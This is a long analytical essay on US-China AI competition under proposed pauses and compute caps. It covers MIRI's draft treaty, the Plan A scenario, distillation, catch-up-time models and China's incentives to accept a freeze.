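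Every Chinese flagship with enough published figures for an estimate exceeds the limit for new models. In pre-training, Kimi K2 used about three times the compute limit, DeepSeek-V3 3.3 times, V4-Pro more than nine times and Qwen3-Max 15 times. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be at about 18 times the limit on the illustrative figures given earlier, though Moonshot hasn't published the real ones. Training in 8-bit arithmetic wouldn't help, since the draft gives no discount for lower precision. Grok 4 is much further over, at 500 times the limit.

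MIRI chose a limit well below the frontier because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars, so any serious lab in either country could afford one. Existing laws set higher thresholds, 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's law, but they impose duties on developers and don't prohibit larger runs. If an agreement made the Californian figure a cap, all the Chinese models with published training compute would be legal, while Grok 4 would be at five times the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* finds that treaty proposals generally favour lower thresholds than existing laws. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already based a draft treaty on compute caps, and proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

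Under MIRI's draft, models trained before the agreement stay in use. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit in mid-2025, many with public weights, and consider it infeasible to stop people from using them. Claude Fable 5.2 and the weaker Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore both remain available. For most users, the gap between these older models would matter more than the gap between new ones, because the new models would at first be worse than the old ones.

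The limit on further training would stop some of the follower's usual improvements and allow others. DeepSeek's $294,000 for the reinforcement learning behind R1 would buy 147,000 chip-hours at $2 an hour. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, that comes to

147,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP

or about twice the limit. The true figure may be lower, because chips are usually less busy when they generate answers than in pre-training. Even so, a lab could hardly use much more reinforcement learning than DeepSeek did for R1, and Moonshot says that its latest upgrade relied on a large increase in post-training.

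Distillation takes far less. If a lab trained Kimi K2, with its 32 billion active parameters, once through the 17 billion tokens estimated earlier for Moonshot's exchanges with Claude, it would use

6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP

which is about 3% of the limit on further training and too little even to need approval. The computing limits would therefore leave Chinese labs room to copy skills from stronger American models, provided that American companies let them query those models. The leader could fine-tune its own models within the same limit but would have no stronger model to copy. The gap between existing models could thus narrow somewhat in coding and other skills that distil well.

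Chinese labs might also learn methods through inspections. Before a run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to report all its code and data, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run. To use a secret technique in such a run, an American lab would first have to get it onto the approved list. The draft includes safeguards against disclosure, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could still leak sensitive information. They also say that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". That seems too strong for models already in use, where much of the lead would survive, but the United States would give up the means to extend it.

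The rules on chips would have mixed effects on China. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, which might end the shortage that limits how many people Chinese labs can serve. But sales of chipmaking equipment would need consent from both the US and China. The ban on advances in chip manufacturing would also stop Chinese chipmakers from catching up if it covered techniques that foreign companies already use.

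### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, July 2026) is a year-by-year scenario of what its authors think governments should do, in which both countries keep advancing for years before they pause. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists three ways the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040, all of which would help a follower: slower research, more transparency from AI labs, and a wider distribution of power among companies and countries.

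Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, describes its terms in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The United States and China first bring nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek then continue training models there under a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same time and rate. People everywhere can use the resulting models, and research is open too. Project leader Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that the plan mostly regulates what people do with giant computing clusters, while ideas must be "totally transparent to the public", according to a commenter who quotes him in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement.

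In the worked example, open research would remove most of the leader's 1.7- to 2.4-fold advantage in methods once the follower adopted the leader's methods. The leader's extra experiments would then help both. Other advantages, such as practical experience and software tuned to particular chips, would spread more slowly. The ceiling would stop the leader from using its larger supply of chips to pull ahead. Alexander calls the result an "enforced tie" and says it would favour China, which is now behind.

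China would reach that tie only if its labs had enough compute to train models up to the ceiling. One participant in the discussion notes that progress in the scenario comes mostly from more compute, because the agreement deliberately holds back algorithmic improvements. If the ceiling rose faster than China's supply of chips, Chinese labs would fall below it even if every method were published. Compute cap-and-trade, which Rodriguez and Cox mention in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, might partly solve this problem. In the scenario, countries use it to limit their economic growth to one doubling a year. How much training compute it would give Chinese labs depends on how governments shared out the allowances.

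The pause comes in the mid-2030s, when AI has reached roughly the level of the best human experts. If the earlier stages worked, it would begin with the two countries nearly level, whereas a pause under MIRI's draft would start from whatever gap existed when it took effect. Accounts of the pause's length differ. Alexander describes spending about ten years making AI safe, although the scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2040. Semafor describes a pause of a couple of years. Rodriguez and Cox say it could continue indefinitely if researchers still didn't know how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.

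Another difference is that MIRI's proposal limits computation, while Plan A limits capability. MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly, but developers can measure it only after training a model, which may be too late, whereas inspectors can check computation in advance. A capability ceiling like Plan A's treats the two countries more equally, since a lab with better methods can't use them to exceed it, but governments would still have to predict which training runs would stay below it.

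People who want a slowdown disagree about Plan A's support for open research. A critic in the discussion fears that researchers will find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wants governments to restrict the spread of such knowledge. Another participant replied that Plan A already includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. A contributor to the plan suggested a different version that would tightly restrict the supply of computation and let algorithmic research continue more slowly, which might by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. That version would shrink the American advantage over China in chips, but the advantage in methods would last unless labs also had to publish them.

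### Why a fixed cap permits more each year

If a cap limits FLOP and research continues, labs can train better models every year without breaking it. Let C be the cap and g the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency. After t years, a run at the cap gives the same capability as a run of

C × gᵗ

would give with today's methods. For a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and a threefold yearly improvement, that is 9 × 10²⁴ after two years. It would reach 5 × 10²⁶, the estimate for Grok 4, after 5.7 years, or after 3.5 years with a sixfold improvement. MIRI assumed that its agreement would take effect one or two years after publication, so the cap would already allow more on its first day than when MIRI chose it.

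This is one of Scher and colleagues' main reasons for restricting research. As the computation needed for a given capability falls, inspectors have to find smaller and smaller chip clusters, until ordinary computers are enough to reach that capability. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the usual rate. If the research ban worked perfectly, g would be one and the cap would allow the same capability indefinitely.

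Without such a ban, governments would have to lower the cap to C ÷ gᵗ to keep the permitted capability constant. If g is 3 per year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 10²³ after two years and 10²² after a little over four. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week, so inspectors would by then have to look for clusters that small.

A falling cap would affect the two sides differently if their methods improved at different rates. If the cap fell by two-thirds each year and the leader's efficiency tripled, the leader's new models would stay at the same level. A follower whose efficiency only doubled would lose a third of its effective compute each year. After two years, its new models would have 44% of the effective compute of its original ones, so it would do better to keep using the old ones. A follower whose efficiency quadrupled each year, perhaps because the leader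 had to publish its methods, would gain a third each year until it caught up. Lowering the cap therefore protects the leader when research is secret, but not when it is shared.

If the cap stayed fixed and research continued, the follower could eventually match even the leader's old model. A falling cap could put that model permanently out of reach, so the power to lower the cap would be valuable. MIRI's draft divides that power between the United States and China. The head of the agreement's technical body could make an urgent change that lasted thirty days, after which either government could veto it.

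## How long would it take them to reach parity?

If American labs halted and Chinese labs carried on, the Chinese labs would probably need between six months and two and a half years to catch up. The range is wide mostly because it is unclear how much of their current speed depends on American work. The published guesses, about six months and about a year, are both in the lower half of the range. If both sides halted, the gap would stay as it was.

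### Counting in compute

A quick estimate needs only two numbers. One is how much less compute the follower has than the leader used for its last model. The other is how fast the compute needed to match that model falls. If the follower has 1/k of the compute and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year,

catch-up time in months = 12 × ln k ÷ ln r

The table applies the published efficiency rates to a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and to one with a thirty-third, the ratio of Qwen3-Max's compute to Grok 4's.

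| Yearly fall in required compute | Follower with 1/10 of the compute | Follower with 1/33 of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 38 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 23 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 15 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 10 months |

The follower would catch up sooner if its own compute also grew. A lab that tripled its efficiency and doubled its training compute every year would increase its effective compute sixfold a year, and would close a tenfold gap in 15 months instead of 25.

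The rates of 16 and 60 measure catch-up, which is what a Chinese lab would be doing, but they include help from the leader that a freeze might remove. For example, a lab that matches a model six months after its release with a tenth of the compute has cut the compute requirement at a rate of 100 times a year, and it may owe much of that to the leader. None of the four rates measures how fast the requirement would fall once the frontier was frozen.

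### Separating own research from diffusion

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the two sources of progress separately. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and his working paper, from November, mainly asks when an agreement to pause AI could hold. It starts from a follower whose capability rises each month by

a + δG

Here a is what the follower's own research adds, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion is proportional to the gap because a lab further behind has more to copy.

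When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the follower's whole speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

If we add a/δ to the gap, the sum shrinks by the same proportion every month. Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after t months is therefore

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when this reaches zero, which gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

The ratio u compares diffusion with own research on the day of the halt. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, its lag was G₀ ÷ (a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

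catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Without diffusion, the ratio of catch-up time to the lag is one, and it rises as diffusion becomes more important. The lag is how long the follower would take to catch up at the speed it had while the leader was still advancing. Part of that speed came from diffusion, which fades as the gap closes because less remains to copy. The follower closes the last part of the gap almost entirely through its own research.

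Suppose the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12. The ratio is then two, which requires u to be about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 3.9 ÷ 4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's progress on the day of the halt. In the earlier example, the leader stood at 150 and gained a point a month, and the follower stood at 144. With these values, the follower gains 0.2 points a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, which closes about 13% of the gap each month. After a halt it would advance like this:

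| Months after the halt | Gap (points) | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The first three points take less than four months and the last three take more than eight.

If diffusion instead ended on the day of the halt, because the leader cut off access to its models and kept its methods secret, the same follower would gain only 0.2 points a month from its own research. It would take about 29 months to gain six points. A follower that had kept pace by its own research alone would need six months. Both would have the same benchmark scores and the same lag on the day of the halt, so we couldn't tell them apart by measuring the lag.

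These values can also be applied to Epoch AI's index. The best Chinese models were five to eight points behind on the release days listed earlier, and the frontier was rising by 14 points a year. If Chinese labs' own research advances at a fifth of the frontier's speed and diffusion closes 13% of the gap each month, they catch up in 10 to 13 months. Without diffusion, they take about two to three years. If their own research matched the frontier's full speed, it alone would close the gap in four and a half to seven months.

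### Growing compute and weaker diffusion

The calculations so far assume that the follower's own research moves at a constant speed. In Gan's full version, it accelerates because the follower's compute doubles every six months and better models help with research. This version also starts at a point AI hasn't yet reached, when models can do all of the software engineering in AI research. In this calibration, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. The catch-up time is again 12 months.

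If diffusion is only half as strong, Gan finds that catching up takes 14.9 months. The constant-speed version would give about 16, and the follower's growing supply of chips makes up the difference. For a follower that gets nothing from diffusion, Gan has a separate formula:

catch-up time = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) ÷ κ]

L is the lag, γ is the growth rate of research capacity (0.058 a month, or doubling every year), and κ is the follower's research capacity relative to the leader's, which is about 0.13 for the calibrated follower. With a lag of six months, the formula gives about 20 months, compared with 29 months at constant speed. The estimate of two and a half years therefore assumes that the follower's research doesn't speed up at all.

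Restrictions on chips have smaller effects in the same model. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. These cuts aren't equally large, so the comparison doesn't show that protecting models works better than restricting chips. In the constant-speed version, reducing either the follower's own research or diffusion by 10% adds about 0.6 months.

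The defences of autumn 2026 mainly protect Claude's reasoning and leave the other routes of diffusion open, so it is hard to say how much they have reduced δ.

Policy before a halt also affects the catch-up time, which in the constant-speed version is at least as long as the lag. If chip controls and action against distillation first increased the lag to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, the follower would need at least that long to catch up, unless its research sped up after the halt.

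### A leader that slows down

A leader that keeps moving slowly can stay ahead indefinitely. If it advances at a steady speed v, the gap settles towards

(v − a) ÷ δ

In the six-point example, if the leader slowed to half its former speed, its lead would shrink from six points to about 2.2 and stay there. But if the leader later stopped completely, the follower would catch up in just under seven months instead of 12.

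The follower overtakes the leader only if the leader advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research, which in the example means less than 0.2 points a month. If the leader slowed to a tenth of its former speed, it would lose first place after about 16 months.

In the full version, the leader at full speed spends half its compute on capability research. Gan calculates that spending about 0.86% would keep it from ever being overtaken, while at 0.5% the follower would pass it after about 20 months. The threshold is so low because of two assumptions that are open to doubt: that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, and that the calibrated follower does very little research of its own.

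### Where the 12 months come from

The 12-month figure is a judgement, as Gan acknowledges. It comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by AI Futures Project that lists ways for the American government to slow its own companies. The post estimates America's "raw capabilities lead" at about four to eight months. It says much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America, so it estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, but it gives no calculation. The group had spent "the better part of a week" on the proposals and presents them as less polished than Plan A.

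The estimate of four to eight months agrees with the measured lags and with Chan's written testimony to the House committee on China that the best Chinese models trail by several months or more. The group extended this to a year based on its sense of how much diffusion matters. Gan then works backwards from the year to find that diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. Because the 80% is derived from the group's guess, it isn't independent evidence that Chinese labs depend on American ones.

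The result is also sensitive to the lag. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months and the lag varies over the group's own range, the constant-speed formulas give:

| Lag | Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time if diffusion ended at the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 67 months |
| 6 months | 80% | 29 months |
| 8 months | 58% | 19 months |

Oddly, a shorter lag implies that the follower's own research is weaker, because the 12 months are held fixed and fading diffusion then has to explain more of the delay. The lags in the table differ by less than reasonable benchmarks disagree, yet the last column ranges from 1.5 to 5.5 years.

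### Does the follower really do so little research?

The calibration implies a surprisingly weak Chinese research effort. At the same capability and date, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed. Gan assumes that speed rises with the square root of compute, so a lab could reach this speed with about 1.7% (0.13²) of the leader's compute.

Real Chinese labs have more compute than that. Estimates of China's compute run from about a twentieth to a fifth of America's. By the AI Futures Project's figures for 2024, DeepSeek had a tenth to a fifth as much as OpenAI. Gan also works out catch-up times for stronger followers that are six months behind at the halt. The second column below shows their compute, calculated by squaring their research speeds.

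| Own research speed relative to the leader's | Equivalent share of the leader's compute | Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 0.27 | about 7% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 0.42 | about 18% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 0.71 | about 50% | none | 6.0 months |
| 1.00 | 100% | none | 4.4 months |

If Chinese labs got as much research out of each chip as American ones, they would catch up in roughly seven and a half to ten months with a twentieth to a fifth of the leader's compute. The time in the last row is shorter than the lag because a follower with the leader's current compute has more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress six months earlier.

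The 1.7% figure may not be as far off as it looks. A lab with few chips needs many of them for final training runs and serving customers, which leaves fewer for experiments. Chinese chips are also harder to combine into large clusters than a count of H100-equivalents suggests. And the 1.7% depends on the square-root assumption. If research speed rose in proportion to compute, a speed of 0.13 would correspond to 13% of the leader's compute, well within the range of real shares. This is only a rough indication, because Gan would have to refit the model to use that assumption, but it means the compute figures don't rule out the 12-month estimate.

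More researchers probably wouldn't make up for the missing chips. *Why America Wins*, by AI Futures Project, concludes that even if China one day had two to four times as much research talent as the United States, the extra talent would barely matter, because experiments need compute. In the project's model of automated research, even a thousandfold increase in talent speeds up progress by a factor of only 25.

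China could raise its research speed much more by pooling its chips. The same forecast gave a single Chinese project 10% of the world's compute and the leading American project 15% to 20%. The Chinese project would then have at least half the leader's compute, and in Gan's table a follower with half needs six months or less to catch up. In November 2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still separate companies with their own supplies of chips. But an American halt might prompt Beijing to combine them, so the lab catching up might be stronger than any Chinese lab at the time of the halt.

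Past lags offer a weak check on the model. While the leader moves at a steady speed v, the lag settles at

(1 − a/v) ÷ δ

With the values from the six-point example, the lag is six months. If the leader doubled its speed and the follower's own research stayed the same, the lag would rise only to 6.8 months, and it could never exceed 7.5 months however fast the leader went. This is because a wider gap gives the follower more to copy through diffusion. Without diffusion, the follower would fall further behind every month.

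When American progress sped up in 2024, Chinese labs behaved more like the first of these followers and still took six to nine months to surpass each new American level. But their own research probably sped up at the same time, as DeepSeek's work on reasoning models suggests. That would also have kept the lag steady, so the history is consistent with a large role for diffusion but doesn't establish one.

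### Does a follower slow down when its leader stops?

People who debate unilateral pauses have long disagreed about how quickly rivals would catch up. Some supporters say a pause in the United States would slow AI progress worldwide, because rivals would lose the research they imitate and take longer to make the same discoveries themselves. AI Futures Project agrees, arguing that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal than if American progress had continued.

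Opponents accept that the follower would slow down somewhat, but still expect the gap to close. They also argue that an early pause slows the follower while models are still relatively harmless, and uses up the lead, which the leader might want later, when stopping for a few months could prevent a catastrophe.

Both sides' main claims are true in Gan's model. In the six-point example, the follower slows from one point a month to 0.2 but still draws level within a year. Their real disagreement is over the size of a, the part of the follower's speed that remains when there is nothing left to copy. A halt slows China greatly and delays parity for a long time if a is small, but barely slows China if a is large.

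Astral Codex Ten's informal account of fast following says that without smuggled chips and American advances, the lag would be a "disastrous" four or five years instead of one or two. That suggests a strong dependence, but the estimate doesn't separate the effect of chips from that of ideas, and a lag of one or two years is well above what the benchmarks show. *America First*, a newsletter essay, notes that nobody measures how much of a non-American release derives from the public capabilities of American models. If the share is high, the essay says, restraint by the United States alone might work nearly as well as a global agreement and could start much sooner. The essay calls its argument speculation.

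Most routes of diffusion would also stay open after a halt, and the people who know the most would have less to do. The leader could try to close these routes, but AI Futures Project warns that very strict security, such as moving researchers to a guarded military base and banning their phones, would make many of them quit. But it also suggests in its August post that slower progress would give American companies time to improve their security, which is now too weak to keep out a determined state.

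The restrictions of autumn 2026 may provide some evidence. If Chinese labs keep up their earlier pace through 2027 with much less access to Claude's reasoning, their own research must contribute more than Gan's calibration implies. If they slow down, the cause will be harder to identify, because the licensing rule on rented chips took effect only weeks after Anthropic announced its defences.

### What equal scores would leave out

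The follower could reach parity for many purposes before the catch-up time was over. In the six-point example, it would be within one point of the leader after about eight months, and Epoch AI treats models that close as equal when it measures the lag between the two countries. Few customers would notice the remaining difference. For other purposes, though, the follower would reach parity well after its scores matched the leader's.

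Reliability is one reason. If a model completes each step of a task with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes a task of n steps with probability

pⁿ

A model that gets 99% of steps right finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right finishes it 90% of the time. On a test of single steps, their scores would differ by less than one percentage point. Kimi K3's result in the 32-step network attack may be an example of this effect. It succeeded once in ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded six and seven times. If all the steps had been equally hard, those results would correspond to per-step success rates of about 93% for Kimi K3 and nearly 99% for the American models.

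Unreleased models could make catching up take much longer. Suppose the leader in the example had a private model three points above its public one when it halted, and nothing about that model leaked. The follower would reach the public level after 12 months, then need about 15 more to cover the other three points through its own research at 0.2 points a month. A hidden advance that hardly changes the measured lag could thus more than double the time to full parity. The time would be shorter if details of the private model leaked or the leader released it after the halt began.

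The follower would also need the chips to run its model. If it had a tenth of the leader's inference compute and its model needed as much compute per task, it could answer a tenth as many questions or run a tenth as many agents. That might not matter to a company that wants one good assistant, but it would matter a lot in cyber operations or automated research, where a government may want thousands of copies at once.

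A halt might even widen this gap. The simplest option AI Futures Project describes would require American companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. The chips now used for research would then run existing models, and engineers would still be allowed to make those models cheaper to run. The group acknowledges that companies might also stockpile training data before the halt to use once it ended.

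The outcome after a restart depends heavily on chips. Gan simulates a leader that halts for 36 months while the follower carries on. The follower catches up after 12 months and moves ahead. But once the leader restarts, it needs less than four months to reach the model's final milestone, AI that surpasses human experts in every field, and it gets there before the follower. The leader's compute has doubled six times during the halt, to 64 times its original level, while the follower has had nobody to copy since it took the lead, and its own research is slow. A follower with stronger research might well reach the milestone first, so this result depends on the same doubtful calibration as the 12-month figure. If the calibration is roughly right, though, a Chinese lab that overtook a halted American one would keep its lead only until the Americans started again.

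## Would the prospect of parity make a pause cheap for China?

China could lose less than the United States from a pause that let Chinese labs catch up, but a pause that kept them behind could be worse for China than continuing to race. Chinese officials have said that AI must stay under human control, but in their main statements since July 2026 they have neither accepted nor rejected a limit on how capable models may become.

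The argument that a pause would be cheap for China runs as follows:

1. China's best models trail America's.
2. If both countries keep racing, China may fall further behind.
3. A freeze would let China draw level.
4. China would therefore give up less than the United States by agreeing to one.

### How well the premises hold

On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese models trailed public American ones by five to eight points at release. It is less certain how much Beijing minds being behind. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told the House committee on China that Chinese policymakers and companies are running several AI races at once, in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. China is doing well in some of these. Its models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and the robot maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid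 robots in 2025. A government that cares most about these other races would gain less from parity at the frontier.

The evidence that racing would leave China further behind is mixed. Since reasoning models appeared, Chinese labs have taken a fairly steady six to nine months to surpass each new American level. If that continued, China would stay about as far behind as it is now. Chip supply and investment suggest a wider gap over the next few years. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to shrink relative to Nvidia's until 2028. Chan notes that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But he also thinks export controls, which slow China in the near term, may speed up its chip industry in the long run. He cites Chinese foundries' plans to increase advanced production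 fivefold within one to two years.

The length of a freeze therefore matters. If China expects to be weakest over the next few years, a two-year pause now would spare it the worst part of the race. A freeze lasting decades would be less attractive, because it would also cover the years when China hopes to have enough chips of its own. It would be less attractive still if it banned better chip manufacturing, as MIRI's draft treaty does.

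Chinese labs could catch up during a freeze if American labs halted alone, or if a cap left Chinese labs room to grow, but not if both countries halted at once.

Even on favourable terms, China's advantage over the United States would fade as the freeze went on. In the six-point example, both sides gain a point a month while racing, and the follower catches up 12 months after the leader halts. Suppose the agreement then requires the follower to stop at the leader's level. The table shows how much progress each side gives up compared with racing.

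| Length of the freeze | Points the leader gives up | Points the follower gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 0.5 |
| 6 months | 6 | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 12 | 6 |
| 2 years | 24 | 18 |
| 3 years | 36 | 30 |

After the first year, the difference stays at six points, the gap that the follower closed. The follower gives up very little in a pause of a few months, but over several years the two sides give up nearly the same amount.

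The follower would also have gained its points at lower cost, because in this example 80% of its progress comes from diffusion while the leader is moving. Suppose that each point is worth 1 to either side, and costs the leader 0.5 but the follower only 0.2. In a two-year freeze, the leader gives up 24 points at a net value of 0.5 each, or 12, and the follower gives up 18 points at 0.8 each, or 14.4. On these invented costs, the follower loses more than the leader in any freeze longer than about 16 months. A pause could still appeal to China, because this calculation leaves out the value of no longer being behind.

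### What parity is worth

Suppose that China's leaders value a lasting lead over the United States at +10, parity at 0 and a lasting deficit at −10. The units are arbitrary, and nobody outside Beijing knows the real values. If the leaders think that racing gives a 20% chance of a lead, a 30% chance of parity and a 50% chance of a deficit, racing is worth

0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × (−10) = −3

A freeze that ended in parity would be worth 0 to China, minus the benefits it would give up by not having stronger models, such as faster economic growth. China should prefer the freeze if those benefits are below 3. A freeze that locked in a deficit of −4 would be worse than racing even if China gave up nothing else.

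The answer is sensitive to China's odds of overtaking. The next table keeps the chance of parity at 30% and varies the other two.

| Chance of a lasting lead | Chance of a lasting deficit | Value of racing | Most that China should forgo for parity | Most that China should forgo for a fixed deficit of −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | −5 | 5 | 1 |
| 20% | 50% | −3 | 3 | nothing; racing is better |
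| 30% | 40% | −1 | 1 | nothing; racing is better |
| 35% | 35% | 0 | nothing | nothing; racing is better |
| 40% | 30% | +1 | nothing; racing is better | nothing; racing is better |

China's leaders should be willing to concede a lot for parity if they expect to lose the AI race, but should refuse it if they expect to win. Because the decision depends on their own estimate of the odds, they could turn down a freeze that outsiders think would help them.

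They have some grounds for confidence. Chan compares China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips to the Manhattan Project, and the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, which they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports his opinion that China is probably many years behind in chips. A country intent on winning the race in the next two years would presumably buy every good chip it could get. If Bessent is right about the orders, Beijing may be preparing for a longer race that it thinks it has a better chance of winning.

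The example also assumes that parity would last, but the race would resume with new odds when the pause ended. If the pause had improved China's odds to 30% for a lead, 40% for parity and 30% for a deficit, the later race would be worth 0, and China should forgo up to 3 for the pause. If American companies had stockpiled chips during the pause and the odds had improved only to 25%, 30% and 45%, the later race would be worth −2, and China should forgo at most 1. Gan's simulation of a restart, in which the halted American leader still reached the final milestone first, is closer to the less favourable case.

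### If AI speeds up AI research

Automated research would make trailing more dangerous. When both sides progress at steady speeds, diffusion limits the gap. In the six-point example, the leader gains 0.8 points a month more than the follower gains from its own research. Diffusion closes 13.3% of the gap each month, which holds it at six points.

Now suppose that every extra point of capability adds k points a month to a lab's own research speed. The leader has more capability, so it gets the bigger boost, and the gap G changes at the rate

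dG/dt = 0.8 + kG − 0.133G

It then settles at

0.8 ÷ (0.133 − k)

which is 9.6 points if k is 0.05 and 24 points if k is 0.1. If k is above 0.133, the gap keeps growing however much the follower copies.

This kind of feedback makes parity a less likely result of racing. If the chance of parity fell from 30% to 10% and the other 20 percentage points went to a lasting deficit, racing would be worth −5, and China should forgo up to 5 for a freeze that ended in parity. If the 20 points went to a lasting Chinese lead instead, racing would be worth −1, and China should forgo at most 1. Higher stakes alone wouldn't change China's choice. It would be the same if stronger AI tripled the value of a lead, the harm of a deficit and the benefits forgone in a freeze.

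A trailing country that believes in this feedback should want a freeze before the feedback starts, while the gap is still small. By autumn 2026, the evidence on whether the feedback had started was still mixed.

### The objection about a permanent ranking

China might refuse any agreement that left its models a year behind American ones. A freeze that held everyone at their current level would make a temporary lag permanent, and inspectors would enforce it. In the payoff example, this is the fixed deficit of −4, which China should reject unless it thinks it has very little chance in the race.

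The usual way round this is to let the follower rise to the cap. If an agreement banned anything stronger than the best American model of the day, Chinese labs could still train their own equivalent. What that permission is worth depends on whether they could use it. Let s be the probability that they reach the cap, and suppose that failure leaves them at −4. Before subtracting any forgone benefits, the freeze is then worth

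−4 × (1 − s)

If racing is worth −3 to China, s has to exceed 25% for China to consider the freeze. At 50%, China should give up at most 1 for the freeze, and at 75%, at most 2. Chip controls and defences against distillation lower s, so a formally equal cap could still leave China behind.

Dario Amodei's September essay shows why Beijing might be suspicious. He called for a slowdown that included China, but also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment so that the United States would keep its edge. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the difficulty as Beijing would see it. If Washington wants cooperation on frontier safety while restricting China's access to frontier compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) also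 reports that an editorial in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

Equal treatment was already official Chinese policy before anyone proposed to pace the frontier. In 2023, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs declared in its Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*) that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. In October 2025, China's delegation to the OPCW, the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, said in a speech on emerging technology (*中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言*) that a few countries must not monopolise the development and governance of AI. According to *America First*, Chinese leaders have also publicly opposed "new historical injustices" in AI, though the essay doesn't give the phrase's context.

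None of these statements is about a pause, but they suggest that Beijing would find it hard to sign an agreement that openly gave the United States a higher limit. An equal cap would be easier to defend at home, even if older American models stayed ahead for years.

### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

China agreed to talks on AI well before the calls for pacing. After Trump's visit to China in May, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the Chinese and US governments would hold a dialogue. He said they should work together to promote AI development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese officials regularly pair development with governance, and a freeze would bring the two goals into conflict.

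Xi Jinping gave a keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026) presents it as a systematic account of China's proposals on AI's opportunities and risks. Xi advocated openness, which observers took to mean open-weight models, and asked countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The translation is from *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a paper by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Some experts thought he was preparing for restrictions on Chinese open-weight models if they became a security problem.

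China Central Television, the state broadcaster, came closer to stating terms in a post around the end of August. According to the Center for American Progress, observers widely read the post as China's conditions for the September talks. One condition was that both sides distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. The other was that the United States show that any rules bind its own companies before it asks China to restrict model releases and disclose risks. The broadcaster suggested investigations and outside audits of companies such as Anthropic.

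The think tank also mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This is the closest any of these statements comes to proposing a limit, but a country that wanted to keep catching up could easily accept it, because it would cover particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, without restricting the wider race.

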